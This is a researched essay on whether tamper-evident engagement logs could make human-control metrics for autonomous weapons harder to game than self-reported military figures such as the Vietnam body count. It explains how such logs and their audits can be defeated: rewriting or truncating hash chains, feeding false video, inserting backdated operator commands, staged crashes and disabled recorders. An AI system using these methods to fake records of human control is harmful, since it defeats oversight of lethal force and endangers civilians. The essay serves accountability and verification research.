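# Whether automated logging makes human-control metrics harder to game than self-reported military statistics

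## Human control over weapons and how it might be measured

Meaningful human control requires that a person with adequate information, time and authority decide on a use of force or effectively govern it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can find, select and strike targets without further action by an operator. It also applies to systems in which software recommends a target and a person approves it. Many governments and campaign groups want to require such control for any attack. If they succeed, someone will have to check whether armed forces comply, probably by using human-control metrics, which are numbers such as how long operators spent on each case or how often they rejected the software's proposals.

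Armies have gamed their own statistics before, most famously the Vietnam body count. Gaming a statistic means improving it without improving what it is supposed to measure. This is easiest when the unit being measured reports the statistic itself. Modern weapons offer another source, the engagement log, in which the weapon and its control station automatically record the data on the screen, the commands, the times and the firing. Whether these logs make human-control metrics harder to game depends first on what control consists of and how much of it they can record.

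### What control requires

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013. It called for such control over individual attacks but left the term largely undefined. Roff, with Richard Moyes of Article 36, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva in April 2016. The paper's two premises are that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any sense that matters. The word "meaningful" mainly signals that states have yet to agree how much control is enough.

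Roff and Moyes name four elements of human control. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, how the weapon works and the setting it will operate in. A person must act while that information is still accurate and must be able to intervene. Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result.

Human control requires an operator to know what the system is doing and have a real chance to stop it. A commander has the heavier responsibility of weighing, for each attack, what she expects of a given weapon in a given place and period against the risk of hitting the wrong target. Roff and Moyes derive this responsibility from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions for civilians. On their reading, a general order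 from a superior does not satisfy the requirement, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

Pakistan's delegation to the Geneva talks later distinguished judgement from control. Judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target.

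A click on "approve" is good evidence of control in Pakistan's sense but poor evidence of judgement. An operator might see a box drawn around a vehicle and approve the strike four seconds later. The log would correctly record that a human authorised the strike, but it might not record that he had no idea why the software had picked that vehicle, or that his superiors expected him never to refuse.

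### Numbers an auditor could compute

Five figures are obvious candidates, because an auditor could calculate all of them from an engagement log.

| Metric | How to get it from a log | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks with a recorded human decision | Attacks with a logged approval, divided by all attacks | Whether a person decided at all |
| Review time | Time of the decision minus the time the case appeared on screen | The thought that went into the decision |
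| Rejection rate | Recommendations rejected, divided by recommendations shown | The reviewer's independence from the machine |
| Information displayed | Images, maps and warnings on screen before the decision | What the operator knew |
| Attacks per operator | Attacks in a shift, divided by operators on duty | The attention available for each attack |

All five measures are proxies for human control. A long review time may reflect careful study or an unrelated interruption, and a short one may follow an hour of watching the same house. The display record shows what was on the screen, but the operator may have taken in less. Attacks per operator is perhaps the most reliable of the five, since someone who handles sixty cases in an hour can spend an average of no more than a minute on each. But it is misleading when several people share the work of one decision, which Roff and Moyes expect to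 happen often.

The rejection rate is the hardest metric to interpret, because very different reviewers can produce the same rate. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *p* of its recommendations, and the reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. The rejection rate is then *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If the reviewer rejects no correct recommendations, a rate of 5 per cent could come from catching every error of software that is wrong one time in twenty, or from missing nine errors in ten from software that is wrong half the time. It could also come from a reviewer who rejects every twentieth recommendation without looking. To tell these reviewers apart, an auditor needs the ground truth, which here means whether each target really was what the software took it for.

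Another problem is that three of the metrics depend on the number of attacks, and the law does not define in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins. Roff and Moyes point out that a single attack can involve many applications of force against many objects, and they worry that autonomy will stretch the concept further. The same events can therefore produce very different figures without anyone falsifying a record. If a commander signs one order for forty strikes and counts them as one attack, the share of attacks with a recorded human decision is 100 per cent. If an auditor counts each strike as an attack, and no one made any further decision, the share is 2.5 per cent.

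### What current rules require anyone to record

Existing policy on autonomous weapons covers human control in some detail but includes very little about recording it. In the United States, the January 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The department's principles for AI, which the directive applies, call for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. These document how engineers built a system, but they are not a log of how a crew used it on a particular occasion.

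Britain's equivalent, which applies to AI generally, is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers responsible officers, ethical risk and assurance over a system's life. Neither document appears to give auditors a review time, rejection rate or other figure for grading control over attacks.

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members proceed by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked there from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. Its draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to ensure it. It said states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, be able to deactivate them in time, and limit the types of target,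 duration, area and number of engagements for a system acting on its own. They should also counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The December draft contained almost nothing about records. It required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations of the law of war. An investigator would certainly want logs, but the draft did not require states to create them and included no metric. The requirement also covered only incidents, while an audit of human control would need to examine ordinary attacks too, including those after which nobody complained.

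A duty to keep records nearly entered the text under the name of traceability. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that participants in a January meeting had noticed that earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked in March for its return, and it was back by the summer. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep a paragraph of the July draft that required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

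The paragraph was dropped at the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Mexico backed the language as a foundation for human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, reports that Russia, India and Israel then objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear, while Italy defended both as safeguards against unintended engagements. A representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which is close to a description of an engagement log. The final report contains none of the four terms. It also omits the draft's limit on how many engagements a system may carry out autonomously, which was the closest the draft came to a countable standard.

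The remaining requirement is "control and human judgment", and several governments have already said they think it adds little. Turkey said in a United Nations transcript of 4 September that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not demand constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia, in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. A state that chooses the form of control would presumably also choose how to measure it. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch was also disappointed but still judged the text a sufficient basis for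 negotiating a treaty.

The report's description of an autonomous weapon also makes one harder to audit, because it covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a networked force, one sensor may find a target, separate software may validate it and a third node may fire, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. The combination that counts as the weapon is therefore not fixed in advance, and neither is the set of machines whose records an auditor would have to collect.

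The chair of the talks clarified the difference between a group of targets that personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses. This matters for the most basic of the five metrics because a log could record an order to attack either one as a human decision, even though a human chose the specific targets only in the case of the formation.

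On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to open a path towards international rules. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most had favoured a binding agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the decision and left open whether any future measures will be binding. There is therefore a process for writing rules, but there is not yet an agreed audit metric or an international duty to keep engagement logs.

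Civilian law has gone further. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and those who deploy them must keep the logs for at least six months, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties. The Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military use, but it shows that legislators can require automatic logging.

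### Four places where a metric can fail

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law explain why any of these figures would change once decisions depended on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued soon afterwards that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Suppose careful operators usually take more than thirty seconds over a case, and an inspectorate therefore makes thirty seconds the minimum. Careless operators will then wait thirty seconds, so review time will no longer separate the two groups, and in a fast engagement the delay may itself do harm.

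An attack happens, it is recorded, someone selects which records to use, and someone draws a judgement from them. People can corrupt a human-control metric at any of these four steps.

The event is what the operator and the machine actually did. The metric can be corrupted at this step even when the record is accurate, for example when an operator just waits out a required thirty-second delay or approves every case without examining it.

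When a military unit reports on itself, a person writes the record and can include events that never happened. Automated logging removes that person, and a cryptographic seal can expose later changes to the file. But somebody still decides which events the machine logs and when its clock starts. Review time, for example, is longer if the clock starts when a case joins the queue than if it starts when the operator opens it. Whoever has custody of the equipment can also switch it off.

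Selecting which records reach the auditor can distort a human-control metric. Suppose a unit carries out 200 attacks and hands over 150 logs, all genuine and all showing human approval. Based on those logs, the share of attacks with a recorded decision is 100 per cent. If the other 50 attacks had no recorded decision, the true share is 75 per cent, but the auditor cannot discover this by testing the 150 logs. The auditor also needs an independent count of attacks to detect that logs are missing.

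Judgement is the step at which an inspector, a minister or a court decides what the figures mean. Without an agreed threshold, the force under review can propose its own. It can claim that thirty seconds is enough time, or present a 5 per cent rejection rate as proof that the software is accurate, although a crew that had stopped checking the output could produce the same rate.

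## How self-reported war statistics were gamed

The Vietnam body count was the number of enemy dead that American and South Vietnamese units reported after a fight. It mattered because the United States hoped to win by killing communist soldiers in South Vietnam faster than the other side could replace them. American commanders tried this because Washington never let them launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. In a guerrilla war, they also had few captured cities by which to judge progress. The historian Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, thinks it was perhaps inevitable that the Americans would rely on statistics instead.

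Four features made the body count easy to game. Units reported their own results, an officer's promotion or removal could depend on the number, hardly anyone could check it later, and headquarters wanted it to be high. Some of the military's other figures had only some of these features, so comparing them with the body count helps show which features led to the gaming.

### Units reported on themselves

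On 16 March 1968, two companies of American soldiers landed by helicopter in Son My, a village in Quang Ngai province. They belonged to Task Force Barker, which Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* describes as a temporary, battalion-sized unit of the 11th Brigade in the Americal Division. Any figure either company reported therefore had to pass through the task force, the brigade and the division before it reached Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon.

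By 8.40 that morning, Company C had reported killing 84 Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents of South Vietnam, in a hamlet the Army called My Lai (4). The Army's later inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers concluded that American troops had massacred noncombatants in two of the village's hamlets. The inquiry could not establish the exact number of victims, but the findings on the website Famous Trials give a toll of at least 175 and possibly more than 400.

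The figure changed again in reports to higher headquarters. According to another part of the inquiry on Famous Trials, an officer above the company took part in or condoned fictitious reports that artillery had killed 69 Viet Cong north of the hamlet. Someone entered the same story in the official records. The dead were actually villagers whom infantrymen had shot at close range elsewhere.

A false report can also move up the chain of command without everyone lying. That afternoon the task force asked the captain of the other company how many women and children his men might have killed, and he answered none. The Peers inquiry, as given by Famous Trials, could not tell whether he knew this was false or had innocently passed on what a lieutenant told him. Each level of command mostly repeated what the level below had reported, so an honest officer's endorsement made the figure look more authoritative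 without adding evidence for it.

False reports could earn commanders money as well as credit. South Vietnamese commanders listed men who did not exist or did not serve, and pocketed their pay. The same fraud later appeared in Afghan payrolls. General William Westmoreland, who led MACV from 1964 to 1968, guessed that such men made up 10 per cent of South Vietnam's nominal strength, while the American adviser John Paul Vann guessed 20 per cent. Moïse points out that nobody could really know the true share.

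### Careers depended on the count

MACV pressed unit commanders hard for high body counts, and an officer who did not report them damaged his chances of promotion. Some of the best evidence of the effect of this pressure comes from the generals in charge. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. Jones (2026) reports from the resulting book, *The War Managers*, that 64 per cent replied and that 61 per cent of those who replied said body counts were "often inflated". Fifty-five per cent also called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress.

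About 111 generals answered, and about 68 of them, or 39 per cent of everyone Kinnard contacted, chose "often inflated". The opinions of the 62 or so who did not answer are unknown, and the survey answer does not show how large the inflation was. Still, these generals had commanded the formations that sent in the reports, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate dishonesty that had happened under them.

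One general wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another said he had never believed the reports of one of his division commanders. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes both generals.

Short tours made the pressure worse. Officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months, while rebuilding a district or winning support for its government took years. According to Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, body count was the only measure a commander could reliably raise before he left. Commanders therefore went looking for battles and gave less attention to slower political work, so the incentive changed how units fought as well as what they recorded.

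Refusing to falsify a report could hurt an officer's career. The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), which the Army's Chief of Staff ordered that April, describes a major who had once refused his superiors' instruction to falsify his company's readiness report. His next efficiency report called him "dogmatic" and said he did not know when to stop discussing a decision. Another major, complaining about figures for soldiers absent without leave, wrote that when commanders have to report on themselves, the honest ones get into trouble and the dishonest ones get promoted.

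The same incentive affected the Hamlet Evaluation System, which from 1967 graded South Vietnam's villages on security and government services. Vietnamese and American officers could influence the grades of the areas they were responsible for, and often raised them. Moïse nevertheless thinks the grades were probably more realistic than the body count.

### Hardly anyone could check

Nobody could count most of the enemy dead. The Americans used artillery and bombing on a huge scale and could seldom inspect the target afterwards. Communist troops carried away many of their dead, and a battlefield could be too dangerous to search. Even when a body was found, it was not necessarily a soldier's, and officers often included civilians killed in crossfire in the count.

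The same military also reported American deaths. It had obvious reasons to prefer low numbers, yet Moïse judges the weekly, monthly and yearly figures for Americans killed in combat to be quite accurate. This is probably because each dead American had a name, a place on a unit's roll and a family who would notice his absence. Self-reported figures can be accurate even when the people reporting them would prefer different numbers, provided that someone else can detect errors.

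Captured weapons offered a rough check on the body count, because a unit could hand in a rifle and figures for weapons were much more reliable than figures for enemy losses. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but only 748 weapons, according to Askonas. That is more than fourteen reported dead for each weapon. The ratio does not prove that the division invented bodies, because survivors may have carried weapons off or many of the dead may have been unarmed villagers. Ewell later received a promotion and a higher command.

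Soldiers could also defeat the weapons check. Officers told the US Army War College researchers that some units had begun keeping captured AK-47 rifles so they could place one beside an unarmed body. The units did this because they feared the press after My Lai was exposed, not to influence the official statistics, but the practice would still have made the weapons check less reliable.

Superiors often did not question the numbers. The War College researchers blamed a lack of time and technical competence in the chain of command, and "a fixation on good news". Officers also complained that with radios and helicopters, statistics reached superiors almost at once, but often without the background needed to understand them.

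### Headquarters wanted better numbers

H. Norman Schwarzkopf led a battalion in Vietnam and later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq. He recalled that people in Vietnam would radio him after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he did not know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

MACV then increased such numbers to allow for wounded men who would later die or never fight again. It added 28 losses for every 100 enemy dead, and by 1967 it added 35. The adjustment was sensible in principle, but it also made invented counts look like estimates. At the 1967 rate, an invented count of 250 dead became about 338 enemy losses.

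Officers who had recently served in Vietnam described similar pressure in the US Army War College seminars. Some had received daily quotas. Others had been told that their count was inadequate and that they should go back and do it again. Brigade commanders had ordered counts "reverified and upped". One young officer had nearly come to blows with an adviser to the South Vietnamese army over a severed arm, because whoever got the arm would get credit for the body.

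This evidence has limits. The researchers collected 415 questionnaires and spoke to about 250 officers, mostly students and staff at Army schools, and warned that the group was not a statistical sample of the officer corps. The account of quotas comes from one of four interviewing teams, so it does not show how many units had them. But distorted reporting was the most common complaint in the written answers, made in 189 of them, and the four teams heard much the same things in different places.

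MACV wanted a low estimate of the enemy's forces because it would suggest the war was going well. By early 1967 its analysts knew that they were seriously undercounting guerrillas, militia and political workers. In August Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, the chief of intelligence, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the one the press already had. MACV's two top generals suggested leaving the militias out of the count.

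The total fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October, although the figures for guerrillas and support troops rose. It fell because MACV changed the definition to exclude militias and political workers. A commander can improve his record in a similar way by counting forty strikes as one attack.

Pressure to report a low total also affected the remaining categories. On 31 January 1968, as the communists' Tet Offensive began, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501. Moïse argues that if MACV had acknowledged the build-up in time, it might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

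Senior officials could also try to suppress unwelcome conclusions drawn from statistics they accepted. In October 1963, State Department analysts showed that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara treated as authoritative. McNamara was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure it never happened again.

### False reports, roughly correct totals

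Despite so much false reporting, the total body count may not have been far too high. Moïse thinks that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where American or South Vietnamese troops could have counted them, and that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the bodies that units falsely claimed.

Askonas writes that the count was apparently off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent, but he gives no calculation. His explanation is that infantry patrols inflated their counts the most, while artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the total, and assessments of them were more controlled and conservative.

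That explanation is hard to accept, because Moïse says troops could rarely inspect the places that artillery and aircraft had hit. History News Network recounts that when Kinnard arrived in 1969 to command an artillery force, he asked to see how his "intelligence targets" were chosen, and a lieutenant showed him by picking points at random from a map. Nobody could carefully estimate the deaths from shells fired that way. Moïse's argument that the errors offset each other is more convincing, though it is also a judgement, since nobody counted the deaths that were missed.

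If he is right, the total could be accurate even though most of the individual claims were false. Suppose 1,000 communist soldiers die and only 400 of their bodies can be counted, but units still report 1,000. The total is right, but 600 of the reported bodies are inventions, duplicates or civilians.

Whether this matters depends on what the figure is for. Errors that cancel out are tolerable in an estimate of the enemy's losses across a whole war, but not in an investigation of what happened in My Lai. An audit of human control is much closer to the investigation, because a careful decision about one target does nothing for the people killed by a careless decision elsewhere.

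### Accurate figures that measure the wrong thing

The dispute over totals shows the difference between falsified and invalid statistics. A falsified figure misstates what it is supposed to count, while an invalid figure may be accurate but counts something that is a poor guide to what its users want to know.

The body count was often falsified, and it was also an invalid measure of progress. American strategy depended on reaching a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. But the United States badly underestimated how many deaths North Vietnam would accept and how far its forces could limit their losses by avoiding battle. A perfect count of the dead would not have corrected either mistake. Askonas therefore rejects the lesson that the Americans, who collected more than 180 metrics through MACV, simply needed more accurate ones.

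In 1964, American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month for weapons and other contraband. The patrols responded by going where fishing boats were crowded together and they could search many quickly, instead of where they were more likely to find insurgents. No one had to lie to do this, so a camera on every patrol vessel would have confirmed the number of searches but would not have revealed the problem.

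Better verification can make an invalid measure more dangerous. Turse's *Civilian Killings Went Unpunished* describes an anonymous letter in which a sergeant alleged that the push for high body counts was leading units to kill civilians on a large scale. A high-level Army review acknowledged the letter's "inescapable logic" and urged the Secretary of the Army to make sure that pressure for *verifiable* counts did not encourage units to inflate them by breaking the rules of engagement. If headquarters credits only kills with a body, a unit can no longer invent one over the radio, but it can still shoot a farmer and have his body counted.

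### Certifying training that never took place

Auditors of human control will ask whether a unit followed a procedure, and will rarely ask for a body count. Officers may have to certify that the procedure was followed. The US Army has long used such certificates in its training system, with poor results.

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) studied how officers cope with more mandatory tasks than they have time for. Their best-known figures show that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days, but these come from a study Wong published in 2002 and do not describe the Army of 2015. More recent support comes from the Army's Inspector General, who visited 16 locations in 2012 and found none where companies preparing for deployment could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

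Since units could rarely admit to falling short, many reported full compliance. One captain said squads would have their smartest member take an online course nine times to get a certificate for each man. A platoon leader found his sergeant printing certificates with soldiers' names on them. In one combat zone, a unit met its quarterly requirement for sexual assault training by gathering the platoons around their radios and telling them not to touch girls.

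Officers also falsified the paperwork for performance reviews. Regulations required them to hold regular counselling sessions with their subordinates, and three people had to initial or digitally sign a form to confirm the dates. Most of the later sessions never happened, so officers made up the dates, making sure that none fell on a weekend.

Wong and Gerras based these findings on discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. They claim that officers routinely lie, but they give no rate because they did not run a survey. Still, officers of different ranks and at different bases described the same practices, and many who admitted to them had at first denied ever sending a false report.

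Staff officers in the Pentagon who received the reports said they knew the data was wrong, and some had sent in bad data themselves in earlier jobs. Wong and Gerras call this a "mutually agreed deception". It suited both sides, because units could get on with work they considered more important and headquarters could show Congress that everyone had complied. Headquarters would therefore have learned little from better ways of detecting false reports.

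American officers were also deceptive about more important matters than an online course. They rated the readiness of the foreign forces they worked with, and a colonel said the ratings fell when a new American unit arrived and recovered by the time it was ready to leave. This made each unit look as though it had achieved something.

Wong and Gerras think that technology made lying easier. An officer who would hate to lie to his superior's face may be comfortable ticking a box or adding a digital signature. They recommend cutting the number of requirements, tolerating honest reports of 85 per cent compliance, and using samples or audits for minor matters instead of asking officers to give their word. Cutting requirements matters because no form of certification will make people comply honestly with rules they have no time to follow.

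### Questions for an audit of human control

A unit that owns both the weapon and its log is reporting on itself. If a commander's next post depends on his operators' review times or rejection rates, he may find ways to improve those numbers without getting anyone to examine targets more carefully.

Statistics from Vietnam were hard to check mostly because bodies were missing. Human-control metrics pose a different difficulty, because people outside the unit may be unable to establish what an operator understood when he pressed the button, or whether the software identified the target correctly. It is also unclear whether anyone at headquarters would want to hear that the figures are bad.

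## How an engagement log is recorded and sealed

The story that artillery had killed 69 Viet Cong near My Lai got into the Army's records because people could still choose what to write after the event. Equipment records an engagement log during the attack. If someone seals the log at once, the force commits to one account before it knows whether anybody will complain.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) made a detailed proposal for recording and sealing engagement logs in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They were trying to work out how a treaty could ban autonomous attacks but still permit remote-controlled ones. The same drone can often do both, and switching between them may take only a software change.

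Inspectors would have to read the code to find out what a drone can do, and armed forces would probably never let them. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that even well-documented software is hard to interpret and that a state could deliberately obscure its code. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that a force could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after each attack whether a person had commanded it, rather than trying to prove that a weapon cannot attack by itself.

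### One attack, step by step

The scheme needs a recorder at the control station and another on the weapon. In Altmann's 2024 version, these are black boxes that belong to the state and hold the full data. Each has a "glass box" beside it, which holds only short codes and is so named because its hardware and software are public.

The black box at the control station keeps the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands that passed through the console, and a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls. It also keeps codes identifying the operator and the commander accountable for the attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggest putting these codes in encrypted physical keys. The operator and commander would have to guard the keys personally, and the weapon would not work without them.

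Suppose an operator uses a drone to fire a missile at a truck. The times are hypothetical.

| Time | At the control station | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | The truck appears on the operator's screen | The camera is sending video |
| 14:02:44.0 | The operator selects the truck | |
| 14:02:58.0 | The operator presses "fire" | |
| 14:02:58.6 | | The missile launches, and the glass box detects this and notes the time |
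| 14:03:01.0 | The glass box hashes the record of the past minute and attaches the time of the fire command, 14:02:58.0 | The glass box hashes the drone's own data |
| 14:03:02.0 | The station sends its code to the drone | The glass box stores the code |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a minute of video into 64 characters, and nobody can reconstruct the video from them. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and the time stamp together a "use of force identifier".

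A treaty body collects the identifiers during on-site inspections, when it also checks that the glass boxes work and that the force has installed them properly. Altmann would also let it download them more often from a national server. The videos stay with the state. Anyone who stole the treaty body's database would learn when and how often a force had attacked, because each identifier includes a time. Gubrud and Altmann were therefore slightly too optimistic in thinking that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish".

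Eight months later, villagers say the truck was carrying civilians, and the treaty body asks for the record. Altmann expects such requests to come months after an attack, so that the answer no longer helps an enemy, but probably not much more than a year after. The treaty body could act on a specific suspicion or pick attacks at random. The inspectors hash the video they receive and compare the result with the code they already hold. If the two match, nobody has changed the video since the treaty body collected the code.

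The inspectors then compare the clocks. The fire command came at 14:02:58.0 and the launch 0.6 seconds later, so the command could have caused the launch. If the launch had come first, the operator could only have approved something the machine had already done. The station's code in the drone's glass box shows that the station and the drone were in contact at about the time of the attack. An auditor can see from the same record that someone made a decision, that the review time was 48 seconds, and what was on the screen.

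Gubrud and Altmann also want states to be able to reveal selected details. A single hash is awkward for this, because cutting anything out of the file changes the code. The usual solution is a hash tree. Divide the record into four pieces, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and seal only the code at the top of the tree:

H( H( H(*a*), H(*b*) ), H( H(*c*), H(*d*) ) )

To reveal only *c*, the state hands over *c*, H(*d*) and H(H(*a*), H(*b*)). The inspectors can rebuild the top code from these without seeing the other three pieces. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach used a tree like this to prove with 3 kilobytes of data that one event belonged to a log of 80 million, where a simple chain of hashes might have needed 800 megabytes. The state still chooses what to reveal, but the inspectors can see that it is withholding something.

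### Chains of hashes

The scheme seals each attack separately, so the hash of one attack contains no information about the attack before it. Engineers who want to protect a whole log usually link the entries in a chain:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record of attack number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on the current record and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier record.

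If someone alters the third record in a log of five attacks, its hash no longer matches the *h*₃ in the log. If someone deletes that record, the checker has to compute the next hash from *h*₂ and *r*₄, but the log's *h*₄ was computed from *h*₃ and *r*₄, so the two don't match.

A person with full control of the log can alter the third record and then repair the break by recomputing *h*₃, *h*₄ and *h*₅. The new chain is consistent, so only someone who already has a copy of the old *h*₃, *h*₄ or *h*₅ can detect the change. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, has this weakness in its audit log. The chain exposes accidents and tampering by people without special access, but an administrator who controls both the log and the checker can rewrite it from any point.

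Removing the end of a log is even easier. If someone deletes the records of the fourth and fifth attacks, the first three still check correctly, because *h*₃ doesn't depend on later records. An outsider will notice the deletion if they hold *h*₅, but not if the last hash they collected was *h*₂.

A log can lose records without any cheating and still pass its check. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) demonstrates this with a log of decisions about what AI agents may do. In one test, the database confirmed each decision slightly before saving it to disk, and Shaw crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that users had already received vanished from the log, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed its check.

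Some newer systems, such as the one in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), encrypt the check codes so that an intruder cannot cut the log short without detection. This should work well against a hacker, but less well against an army that owns the machine and may be able to get its keys.

The protection therefore depends on how soon a hash leaves the force's custody. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey let designers choose how often a machine reports to a trusted one, and say it should report more often the more often they expect someone to take it over. If the treaty body downloads hashes at 18:00 every day, the force has almost four hours after the truck attack to replace the record and its hash together, provided it can also get into the glass boxes. If the body collects hashes only at inspections twice a year, the force may have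 months to do this.

Hashes are short, so sending them is rarely difficult. Schneier and Kelsey calculated that a machine could register a new log with about 22 digits read out over a telephone line. They also suggested that machines enter one another's hashes in their own logs, so that anyone rewriting one log would have to rewrite the others. In an army, this would make it harder for a single unit to deceive headquarters, but headquarters could still order every unit to make the same change.

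The keeper of the hashes should be outside the chain of command, because the body count showed that headquarters can want false figures as much as the unit does. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same point about Amazon's log service for cloud customers, which works only as long as Amazon is not a party to the dispute. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes even before there is a treaty. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, but states could put pressure on a treaty body too.

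American legislators have so far focused more on making records than on who holds them. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require records of targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions that are protected against tampering and detailed enough for later review. But its auditing provision refers to Department of Defense personnel with the right clearance, so the department would audit its own records.

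### Four ways to cheat

If an outside party holds a record's hash, a force cannot later edit that record undetected, but it can still feed in false data, make no record at all, or approve attacks that nobody has examined.

Editing is the easiest kind of tampering to deal with. Suppose an officer learns of the villagers' complaint and cuts the ten seconds of video in which children climb into the truck. The shortened file has a different hash, so the inspectors reject it. The officer can still say that the file is lost, but the treaty body knows that a record existed and exactly when the force made it. When a battalion radioed in 250 dead, nobody in Saigon had this kind of information.

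False data is harder to catch, because the seal protects a false record just as well as a true one. A force could play footage of a different truck into the recorder, or lend the commander's key to a sergeant. It could also let the software fire on its own and then insert an operator's command with an earlier time. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes John Kelsey, who helped design one of the classic sealed logs, conceding that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes an entry.

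The scheme makes this kind of lie more difficult. A forger must make the screen video, the video of the hands, the commands and the drone's data all agree before the hashes leave the building, without waiting to find out what the villagers saw. This is probably the best argument for sealing logs quickly, since people who make up a story in advance will often get something wrong.

Gubrud and Altmann admit, however, that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. A key shows only that the key was present, and a video of hands does not show whose they are. The order of the timestamps also does not prove that the command caused the launch. If the log records a command at 14:02:58.0 and a launch at 14:02:58.6, the drone may have obeyed its operator, or it may have been going to fire at that moment regardless of what the operator did.

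The simplest way for a crew to avoid an awkward record is to use a weapon that has no recorder, or to switch the recorder off. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) discusses a subtler method, in which the attacker crashes the system so that the crash appears to explain the missing entries. That excuse would usually be believable in a war, where equipment breaks and burns every day.

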